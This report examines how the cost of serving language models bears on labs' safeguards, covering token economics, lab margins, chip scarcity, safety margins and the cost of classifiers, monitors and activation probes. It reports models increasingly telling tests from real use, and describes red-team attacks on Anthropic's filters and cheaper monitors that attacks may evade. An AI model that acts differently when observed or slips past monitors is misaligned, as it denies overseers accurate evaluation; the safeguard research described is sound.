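# How the cost of running AI models affects the safeguards labs deploy with them

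## Serving costs, safeguards and safety margins

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, which produce text and computer code and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. Every answer takes computing power, and so do many of the protections around the model, such as the filters that screen requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A company short of money or chips could cut back on those protections, or serve a smaller or compressed model that declines fewer dangerous requests. The suspicion that companies do this, and that the cost of answering users therefore makes AI less safe, is hard to check because it involves claims about accounting and engineering as well as about what companies choose.

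### What a request costs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. It uses its weights to turn input tokens into output tokens. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it uses chips for every request.

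Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic of running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The chips first process the whole request in parallel and store the intermediate results. They then generate the answer one token at a time, fetching the weights from memory again for each token. At half a byte per weight, each fetch moves 500 gigabytes and takes the rack a little under a thousandth of a second. A 1,000-token answer therefore needs about 0.87 seconds of fetching, whether the rack is serving one person or several hundred.

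Providers spread that fixed cost by processing many users' requests in a batch. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, an 8,000-token request would occupy the rack for about 870 milliseconds if processed alone, but would account for about 1.5 milliseconds in a batch of 870 users. Larger batches save nothing more per request. Each request still needs its own arithmetic, so an AI model, unlike a website, can't serve one more user at almost no cost.

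Requests also differ greatly in cost. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if every request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each came with 128,000, as long agentic tasks may. Models that reason at length before answering cost more because the provider has to generate the reasoning as well as the answer. Faster answers also cost more per token, a trade-off that Erdil (2025) modelled in *Inference economics of language models*. A safety check that must finish before the user sees anything takes up some of the time the user is willing to wait.

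Serving cost is what a provider spends on computing to answer users' requests. It excludes the computing used for research and for training new models, which can be the larger part of a provider's computing costs. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported computing costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and attributed less than a third of that to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

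We can't infer a provider's costs from its prices. Customers who pay per token pay roughly in proportion to the computing they use, but subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that someone who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so a $20 subscriber can easily use more than $20 of computing. A provider may also sell below cost to win customers, or well above it. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, can shrink even when prices stay the same.

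Money and chips are separate constraints. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic's case to argue that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing at the frontier. The factories that make chips, memory and power equipment cannot quickly multiply their output. Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens around tenfold, but warned that its demand figures were highly uncertain. Scarcity also varies over time. Late in 2026, brokers described AI startups that had rented more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

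Whether a provider is short of money or short of chips matters for safeguards. A provider short of money can borrow or raise prices, but one short of chips has to turn some users away however much it borrows. Any chips it uses for safety checks are then unavailable to serve customers.

### Safeguards and when each is paid for

A safeguard is anything that prevents or detects harmful use or behaviour of a deployed model. Developers can train safeguards into the model, or run them beside it because people usually use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers usually stack safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk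 management, found developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes layers ranging from writing the usage policy to looking for new kinds of misuse.

For a question about serving cost, the useful way to sort these measures is by what triggers the bill.

Developers pay for training once per model. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists protections that include removing dangerous material from the training data, fine-tuning the model on examples of refusal, and rewarding it for answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. Leaving out this work would not make each answer cheaper to produce, so serving costs do not directly pressure developers to skip it.

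*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think about the company's safety policies while they answer, and any tokens spent on that thinking add to the cost of each request. A trained-in safeguard is also part of the model's weights, so it may change unintentionally when a developer changes the weights to save money. The developer can do this by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization) or by training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs (distillation).

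Classifiers and monitoring add a cost to every request they cover. A classifier is a model that labels a request or answer as harmful or harmless. The most expensive kind is generally a full language model instructed to look for harm. A model trained for the purpose is usually cheaper, and cheaper still is an activation probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the cost grows with the number of inputs, and that a smaller monitor reduces it but may be less accurate. Developers can also reserve the expensive check for suspicious cases. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology, and sends only that content to a slower model that reasons about the policy.

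Human review adds a cost for each flagged case. People may be harder to fool than software in ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and a company cannot easily match hiring to traffic. Their workload depends on the quality of the earlier filter. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a filter that flags one in 10,000 gives reviewers 1,000 cases, while one that flags one in 1,000 gives them 10,000, most of which may be innocent.

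Safeguards inconvenience users as well as adding to a lab's computing and wage bills. Strict filters decline legitimate questions from doctors and security researchers, and checks delay answers. A lab that loosens a filter may therefore be responding to annoyed customers rather than to its computing bill. Anyone who attributes the change to serving costs has to distinguish these two motives.

Safety overhead is the computing that safeguards use, as a percentage of the computing used by the model they monitor. If an answer takes 100 units and the checks on it take 5, the overhead is 5%. Published figures do not always use this denominator. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total contained only the model and the safety reasoning, the overhead would be 16 parts to 84, or 19%, but OpenAI did not define the total. Overhead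 can also change when the protection does not. If a developer halves the computing needed for the answer to 50 units and the checks still take 5, the overhead doubles to 10%.

### Safety margin

A safety margin is the protection in place beyond the minimum that a developer or regulator judges the risk to require. It exists because that judgement may be wrong.

European regulation uses the term "safety margin" in much this sense. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that AI companies can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, and that users bypass or disable the safeguards. Measure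 7.2 requires signatories to give details of their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office.

There is no unit for measuring a safety margin. The Commission's text allows risk estimates to be expressed as scores, matrices or probabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field lacks reliable methods for assessing how well alignment training works. Most of what we can establish about margins therefore comes from comparisons, such as running the same attacks on the same system before and after a change. Such a comparison can show that protection fell, but deciding whether it fell below what the risk requires takes further judgement.

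A safety margin is meant to cover what a test leaves out, and passing the test does not show that the margin is adequate. If a developer requires its filters to stop 90 of 100 test attacks, systems that stop 91 and 99 both pass, but the first has almost no margin for attacks the testers did not think of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

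Safety spending is not an adequate substitute for the safety margin, although it is the easiest of these quantities to count and the most tempting one to use instead. An example with two hypothetical labs shows why.

If a lab finds a monitoring method that costs half as much and catches as many attacks, its spending and overhead fall by half but its safety margin stays the same. Measuring safety by spending would show a decline that had not happened. Recital 6 of the European text says that equal or better safety by more efficient means should count as an advance in the state of the art. However, the lab could be wrong that the new monitor catches as many attacks. If it compared the monitors only on last year's attacks, and the new one is easier to evade with this year's, the margin has shrunk without the lab knowing.

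The other lab keeps its monitoring spending the same for two years while its model becomes more dangerous. At the start, a would-be poisoner could get little from the model that wasn't available in a library. By the end, a novice can get guidance from it through the difficult steps. The filter still misses 5 in 100 harmful requests, but each miss is now far more serious. The minimum protection that the risk requires has therefore risen and the safety margin has shrunk, though the lab's accounts don't show this. The Frontier Model Forum describes a practice meant to prevent this loss of margin, in which developers apply stricter safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous ability.

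A safety margin can stay the same when the safety budget falls, and it can vanish even when the budget holds steady, so the claim worth testing is about margins.

### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim that serving costs thin the safety margin has four premises:

1. Serving costs constrain the labs.
2. Safeguards take a noticeable share of those costs.
3. The cheaper substitutes protect less.
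4. Labs choose those substitutes over higher prices, less service or better engineering.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. They are probably not independent, since a severe chip shortage would make the first more likely and perhaps the fourth as well, but the calculation shows why one premise that seems well supported is not enough to accept the conclusion.

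In the first premise, a constraint means that a lab must give something up to keep serving its models. Expense alone isn't enough, because a lab with rich investors can lose money on every subscriber for years. The lab also need not be short of money to be constrained. Research and customer service use the same chips, so even a profitable lab may want to use fewer of them to serve customers.

The share in the second premise determines how much a lab could save by weakening its safeguards. If all the checks together added a tenth of a percent to the cost of an answer, no sensible manager would weaken them to save computing. The choice of model can also add to the cost of safeguards. If the best trained-in refusals come only with the large, uncompressed model, the extra cost of running that model is part of the cost of protection, and a lab could avoid it by serving a smaller or compressed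 model, without changing any filters.

Testing the third premise requires experiments rather than financial accounts. The premise fails wherever a cheaper monitor or model protects as well as the one it replaces, as in the lab that halved its bill. Whether it holds may well depend on the method. A result for a small open model also may not carry over to a large commercial one with several more layers of safeguards.

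The fourth premise is about labs' decisions, few of which outsiders see. A lab under cost pressure has alternatives to weakening its safeguards. It can raise prices or limit usage, and Heim's impression in spring 2026 was that the companies preferred usage limits. It can also improve its engineering. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks all of them in one pass, which Epoch AI estimates raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Making a smaller model the default is a cut in service, but it reduces protection only if the smaller model or the checks around it are weaker.

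Even when a lab has clearly weakened a safeguard, cost may not be the reason. The lab may have wanted fewer complaints about refusals, or an earlier release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management. Supporting the fourth premise therefore requires evidence that the lab weakened the safeguard because of the cost of running the stronger one.

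## Whether serving costs constrain the labs

Serving costs could constrain a lab if an answer costs more to produce than it earns, or if it occupies chips that the lab wants for something else. The accounts Anthropic published before listing its shares allow a rough test of both possibilities. In the first half of 2026, its customers paid several times what the company spent on computing to answer them. In the following quarter, it spent $5 billion on short-term computing and made a loss. Chips therefore look like a stronger constraint than money, at least for customers who pay by the token.

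### Public prices

Providers quote separate prices per million input and output tokens. Most of the prices below come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's rate card and Google's price list. The price of GPT-6 Luna comes from the vendor Yotta Labs (2026), and that of Gemini 4 Argon comes from CostBench's comparison page, *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing*.

| Company | Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
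|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (from December 1, 2026) | 4.00 | 20.00 |
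| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (until December 31, 2026) | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2.50 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Google sold Argon at a promotional half price until the end of November. Its 3.7 Flash is still at a promotional price and will cost twice as much from January.

Anthropic charges 80 times as much per token for its largest model in the table as for its smallest, and OpenAI charges 100 times as much. The gap in serving cost may be narrower or wider. Haiku 5.5 has the same price as GPT-6 Luna, and Sonnet 5.5 has the same price as GPT-6 Sol. Two companies running different models are unlikely to have identical costs, so at least one of them probably considers the other's prices when setting its own.

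### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

Anthropic's prices have fallen in every tier in about a year. In October 2025 it charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.1, $3 for Sonnet 4.5 and $1 for Haiku 4.5. Their successors cost $4, $2 and 10 cents. The effective drop for Opus is a little smaller, because the software that cuts text into tokens changed with Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that the same text may now produce up to 35% more tokens. Text that produces 35% more tokens now costs $5.40 where it used to cost $15.

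Google's smallest models have become more expensive. Google charges $0.40 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, $1.50 for 3.1 Flash-Lite and $2.50 for 3.5 Flash-Lite. Customers who move to each new version pay more, but presumably get a more capable model.

Prices for flagship models have shown little steady decline, unlike those for cheaper models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compiled token prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that the price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. For flagship models, a steady exponential decline accounted for only about 3% of the variation in price. Du attributed this to reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that answer without reasoning first.

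These figures are for a tier of the market, whose models improve from year to year. The price of a fixed level of ability falls much faster. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that it falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort needed about 5 million. The token count fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

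This decline has several causes. Developers distil large models into smaller ones and train models to reason more concisely. Engineers get more tokens out of each chip, and each generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may overstate how quickly real ability gets cheaper. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the fall at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, but Epoch AI now considers it poor evidence on this point, partly because it left out reasoning models.

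The philosopher Toby Ord argued that recent progress depends on models thinking for longer, which creates a lasting expense because a provider pays for the thinking at every use. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any given task soon falls. A job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years if costs fell tenfold each year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

Both can be right, because labs keep releasing more capable models. Each new flagship can do tasks that no other model can, but at flagship prices. This matters especially for safeguards, because the most capable models have the most dangerous abilities and their prices have fallen least.

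A customer's bill can rise even as token prices fall. Suppose that in October 2025 a programmer pasted a faulty function into Sonnet 4.5 and got a correction back, using 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A year later the programmer gives the same fault to an agent running on Sonnet 5.5, which finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests in 20 steps. At each step the agent writes 500 tokens and rereads the full record of its work, which grows by 2,000 tokens a step. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last, for a total of 420,000 over the 20 steps.

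| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost at Anthropic's list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange with Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $0.021 |
| 20-step agent on Sonnet 5.5, 2026 | 420,000 | 10,000 | $0.94 |
| The same agent with caching | 420,000 | 10,000 | $0.24 |

Although the price per token has fallen by a third, the number of tokens has risen 143-fold, and the bill is 45 times as high without caching. With caching, the provider keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed, and Anthropic charges only 5% of the normal input price when Sonnet 5.5 reads that text again. The agent then costs 11 times as much as the single exchange. Longer tasks widen the gap, because an agent that took 40 steps would read 1.64 million tokens, nearly four times as many as one that took 20.

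Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a model that can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. No recorded price decline has been that fast. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reported that, across the industry, usage is growing faster than computing is getting cheaper, so total spending is rising.

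### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Rising serving costs are a problem for a provider only if revenue doesn't rise with them. Anthropic's gross margin was modest in 2025. Using figures published by The Information, Epoch AI estimated that the company had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that it spent $2.7 billion on inference. Training and research cost another $4.1 billion.

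Anthropic's serving costs fell sharply relative to its revenue in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that documents for prospective investors put revenue at $4.73 billion in the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion in the second, or at least $16.2 billion for the half-year. Anthropic's computing costs over the same six months were $8.9 billion, and it attributed less than a third of that, at most about $3 billion, to serving customers. Serving customers therefore cost no more than about 18 cents in computing for each dollar of revenue.

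The gross margin was not necessarily 82%, because it also takes in direct costs other than computing, and the result depends on whether Anthropic counted free users among the customers it served. Collins (2026) also points out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic books sales through cloud marketplaces gross, so its revenue includes whatever the cloud company keeps. If a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and the computing costs $18, then computing is 18% of the revenue Anthropic reports but 22.5% of the money it receives. A correction of that size would still leave the ratio far below the 60 cents of 2025.

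Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributed the loss to computing that the company had taken on short-term contracts. Revenue reached $16.95 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But quarterly growth slowed to 47%, after revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported this slowdown alongside the jump in costs.

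The loss surprised close observers. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). If that meant operating profit, the forecast was wrong by more than $1.5 billion. Outside estimates of a lab's margins can evidently go out of date within a quarter.

Individual answers probably remained profitable. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure in the quarter at nearly $10 billion, so the short-term contracts made up about half. Even on the pessimistic assumption that all $5 billion of the short-term computing and a third of the remainder went to serving customers, serving would have cost about $6.7 billion, or 39 cents per dollar of revenue. The company as a whole lost money because it also pays for research, training and staff.

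Less is public about OpenAI's costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. OpenAI's revenue has thus grown at a similar pace to its spending on computing, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its computing, which rose fourfold a year. There is no comparable sign that OpenAI's margin per request has widened, so Anthropic's figures can't be assumed to hold for the whole industry.

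The improvement at Anthropic is a serious objection to the first premise. Suppose safety checks add 10% to the cost of computing. If an answer that sells for a dollar takes 60 cents of computing, the checks cost 6 cents; if it takes 18 cents, they cost 1.8 cents. A company that spends so little of each dollar on computing has little reason to weaken its safeguards to save on it, though it might weaken them for other reasons.

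Money could still become tight later. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and it must meet those obligations even if growth stalls. Hutcheson noted in August that the largest labs were planning construction that would cost far more than their current profits, though he did not expect financing to be the first limit they reached.

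### Subscribers and free users

An average over all customers doesn't show which ones lose the company money. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. Because subscribers pay a flat fee, every additional token the provider processes for them, including any that a safeguard uses, reduces the provider's margin.

People often value a subscriber's use at list prices, which can overstate what that subscriber costs the provider. For example, a subscriber who pays $200 a month might run agents that use $2,000 of tokens at list price. If computing costs the provider 20 cents for every dollar of list price, serving that subscriber costs $400, so the provider loses $200 rather than $1,800. It would break even at $1,000 of use at list price.

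Light users can offset the loss on the heavy user. If nine other subscribers each use $200 worth of tokens at list price, they cost the provider $40 apiece. The ten together pay $2,000 and cost $760. A plan can therefore lose a lot on some subscribers and still make money, provided the light users stay. The danger for the provider is that agents turn light users into heavy ones. If all ten used $2,000 worth of tokens, they would cost $4,000 and still pay only $2,000.

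The objection from high margins doesn't apply to free users, because they bring in no fees to offset the expense of each answer and each check on it. Google, for example, lets developers use several Gemini models for free, within limits, and in return may use what they submit to improve its products. If cash pressure leads a lab to economise on safeguards, it is most likely to do so in free services and heavily used flat-rate plans.

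### Price competition

Anthropic can keep its margins only as long as its customers accept its prices. Open-weight models threaten those margins because any company with suitable chips can download the weights and sell access. These hosts have no training costs to recover, so competition among them pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of serving it. A lab that has to pay for its own research can't match those prices indefinitely.

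Customers have also begun to object to their bills. Forrester reported in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that some organisations had already pulled back from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because of its running costs. It expected Anthropic to favour cost efficiency over new abilities in Claude Code for a while. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* attributes Google's emphasis on price at the launch of Gemini 3.6 Flash to open-source models and complaints from businesses. Google designed the model to take fewer reasoning steps and make fewer calls to outside tools.

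This kind of efficiency lowers the customer's bill and the provider's computing cost for each task. Its effect on safety depends on which steps the model skips, because training a model to think less could also shorten its reasoning about safety policies. Nothing in Google's announcement suggests that this happened with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Labs seem able to charge a good deal for their best models but much less able to do so for small ones, which compete with many substitutes. OpenAI halved the prices of its middle and small models in September, but according to Yotta Labs it had launched GPT-6 Astra the same month at double the list price of its previous flagship. Anthropic cut the price of Fable by a fifth between versions 5.1 and 5.2, but Fable still cost twice as much as Opus. Google evidently expects to keep customers after its promotional prices end. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly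 half even in the quarter in which growth slowed.

### Chips and what else they could do

A lab with high margins can pay for a check but may still lack a chip to run it on. The overview of AI chips listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, updated in November 2026, describes demand as continuing to outstrip supply. Engineers have been getting more out of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. It roughly estimates that demand for tokens is growing faster than either, at around tenfold a year.

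Anthropic's third quarter is the best evidence that the shortage affects a leading lab. The company was profitable and could have stayed profitable by declining the short-term contracts. It took $5 billion worth of them, enough to wipe out the profit, which suggests that it valued getting the chips immediately more than making a profit. Short-term computing can be used to serve customers or run experiments, so the purchase shows that Anthropic wanted more chips but doesn't by itself show that customers were going unserved.

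When chips are scarce, the real cost of a safeguard is its opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the chips would have done. Suppose a lab's chips are fully occupied, customers are waiting, and each dollar of revenue takes 18 cents of computing. If the lab adds checks that increase the chip time per answer by 10%, the same chips produce about 91 answers for every 100 they produced before. For every $100 the lab used to earn, the checks would account for about $1.60 of its computing costs, but the lab would lose about $9 in sales.

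High margins therefore weaken the objection that is based on them. The more a lab earns from an hour of chip time, the less it notices the cash cost of a safeguard and the more revenue it gives up by running one. If computing had cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, the same checks would have had a recorded cost of about $5.50 and still led to $9 in lost sales, so the recorded cost would have been much closer to the real one.

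That calculation gives the upper limit, and two things can lower the cost. The first is timing, because a check run on idle chips costs little more than the electricity. Labs already treat busy and quiet hours differently. Axios reported that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, and Anthropic charges half price for work it can do in its own time and double for faster answers from its top models. A filter that must finish before the user sees an answer needs chips even at the busiest times, so a shortage of chips ought to constrain it more than a review of yesterday's conversations, which can wait until night.

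A lab can also rent more chips. If the lab in the example could replace the computing its checks use at twice the normal cost, the checks would cost about $3.60 for every $100 of sales, and the lab would lose no customers. Anthropic's short-term contracts show that a rich lab can find extra chips during a shortage if it pays more. Epoch AI observes that much of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the top labs, and that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their capacity faster than the world's total has grown.

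A lab can also run safeguards on chips it would otherwise use for research. Unlike lost sales, the lost research has no obvious dollar amount. A lab that believes it is in a close race may value an hour of experiments more than an hour of paid traffic, and its managers may then see a safeguard as delaying the next model.

The first premise therefore holds in the sense that matters to the argument, because a lab gives something up whenever it commits chips to serving and checking. It is much weaker as a claim about cash. The remaining pressure is proportional to how much computing the safeguards use. At an overhead of 0.1%, the lab in the example would lose 10 cents of every $100 in sales. The pressure may increase if the top labs take a much larger share of the world's computing within a few years, a possibility Epoch AI raises. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips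 the world can make. With fewer chips left to rent, a lab that wanted to run more checks would have to take the computing from its own customers or researchers.

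## What monitoring costs and how it has been made cheaper

Published estimates of the computing that safety checks use range from about 1% to roughly 100% of what the model itself needs. Anthropic estimated 23.7% for a set of filters in early 2025 and about 1% for their successor a year later. The second premise, that safeguards take a noticeable share of serving costs, was therefore true of the older filters but is mostly false of the newer ones, at least for the narrow range of harms they cover. Outside attackers found proportionally fewer vulnerabilities in the newer filters, but they found too few in either set for the comparison to show much.

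### Separate classifiers

Anthropic's older filters were separate language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution, and had a language model write example conversations of both kinds. They used these conversations to train one classifier to judge the user's request and another to judge the answer. The answer classifier estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, so the system can stop an answer partway and users don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked.

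Anthropic built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding. It invited 405 outsiders to break the system and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten test questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product.

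To make a practical version, the researchers switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. They reported that this version added 23.7% overhead and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The success rate of a set of automated attacks fell from 86% to under 5%.

Both figures are approximate. The researchers calculated the overhead from estimated costs per token on a sample of real queries and assumed an efficient implementation. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations.

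Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that, at the same false-alarm rate, the smaller, cheaper ones caught fewer attacks. When they replayed a sample of the outsiders' attacks, however, the improved Haiku system stopped more of them than the Sonnet prototype had, presumably because better training data more than made up for the smaller model. The test favoured the newer system somewhat, since the outsiders had aimed their attacks at the older one.

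A monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service if it ran on every interaction, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), an account of Google DeepMind's work on monitoring.

The cost of monitoring an agent also depends on how often the monitor rereads earlier steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) breaks the cost of a language-model monitor into the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes, each multiplied by its price. The record of the 20-step agent described earlier grows by 2,000 tokens a step, so a monitor that reads each step once reads 40,000 tokens in total. A monitor that rereads the full record after every step reads 420,000, as many as the agent itself, although caching would make most of them cheaper. Some of the monitors in the benchmark also judge each case five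 times and average the scores, which multiplies the cost of the tokens they write by five.

### Why the percentage depends on the guarded model

Overhead is the cost of the classifiers divided by the cost of the model they guard, so it falls when that model is more expensive. If a conversation costs 100 units on the main model and 23.7 units on the classifiers, the overhead is 23.7%. With the same classifiers on a model that costs 500 units, it is 4.7%. In 2025 Anthropic charged five times as much for Opus as for Sonnet, so a fivefold difference in cost is realistic if costs roughly follow prices.

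The same check adds proportionally more to the cost of running a small model than a large one. A Haiku-sized classifier that reads everything a Haiku-sized model reads and writes could come close to doubling the cost of running that model. If serving costs differed as much as Anthropic's prices do, a separate check that added 1% to the cost of Fable 5.2 would add 80% to the cost of Haiku 5.5. A less capable model can usually do less harm, which may justify weaker safeguards, but the cost of checks gives a lab an incentive to weaken them even when that isn't justified.

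The monitor's share of the total running cost shrinks as the model grows, but only up to a point. A more capable model can produce text that a small classifier can't interpret, and the lab may then have to pay for a larger classifier too.

### The effect on gross margin

Suppose a lab has revenue of 100 and spends 35 on serving before it adds any checks, which leaves 65. The table shows the effect of checking all its traffic.

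| Overhead | Cost of the checks | Left from revenue of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65 |
| 1% | 0.35 | 64.7 |
| 20% | 7 | 58 |
| 23.7% | 8.3 | 56.7 |

The 20% row is close to the 19% that OpenAI's highest published figure for safety reasoning may imply. Any finance department would care about losing seven or eight points of margin, but probably not a third of a point. Anthropic's serving cost in early 2026 was roughly 18% of revenue, so an overhead of 23.7% would reduce its margin by 4.3 points.

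If a lab has no spare chips, adding the older classifiers reduces its output from 100 answers to 81, while an overhead of 1% would reduce it to 99.

### Wrongful refusals

A filter also makes a lab's service less useful each time it refuses a harmless request. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a wrongful refusal rate of 0.38% means 38,000 wrongful refusals a day. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons filter raised refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so it most inconvenienced people with a professional or academic interest in the subject.

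*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still barred work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the lifted blocks had fallen on harmless questions, the change reduced protection very little.

A lab can save computing by using a weaker classifier and still catch as many attacks if it sets the threshold low enough. The classifier will then refuse more innocent users, so a fair comparison of a cheap monitor and an expensive one has to hold the refusal rate constant.

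### Activation probes

The largest savings came from activation probes. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Developers run the model on thousands of conversations they have labelled harmful or harmless, and adjust the weights until the scores match the labels.

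*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed to run a probe with that needed to run a separate classifier. In a model with 46 layers that each produce 4,096 activations per token, a probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

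Copying the activations out of the model seems to slow it down very little, based on the only published measurement. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports no detectable delay on a small open model handling one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay with eight at once. These figures don't include the time taken by the probe's own arithmetic.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compares detectors that need little computing with separate language models used as classifiers. The team trained several kinds of detector on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computing as the main model. A copy of the main model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, did about as well as a separate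 classifier that used 25% as much computing as the main model, while using perhaps 4% itself. The 4% is illustrative because Anthropic keeps the exact size of its models secret.

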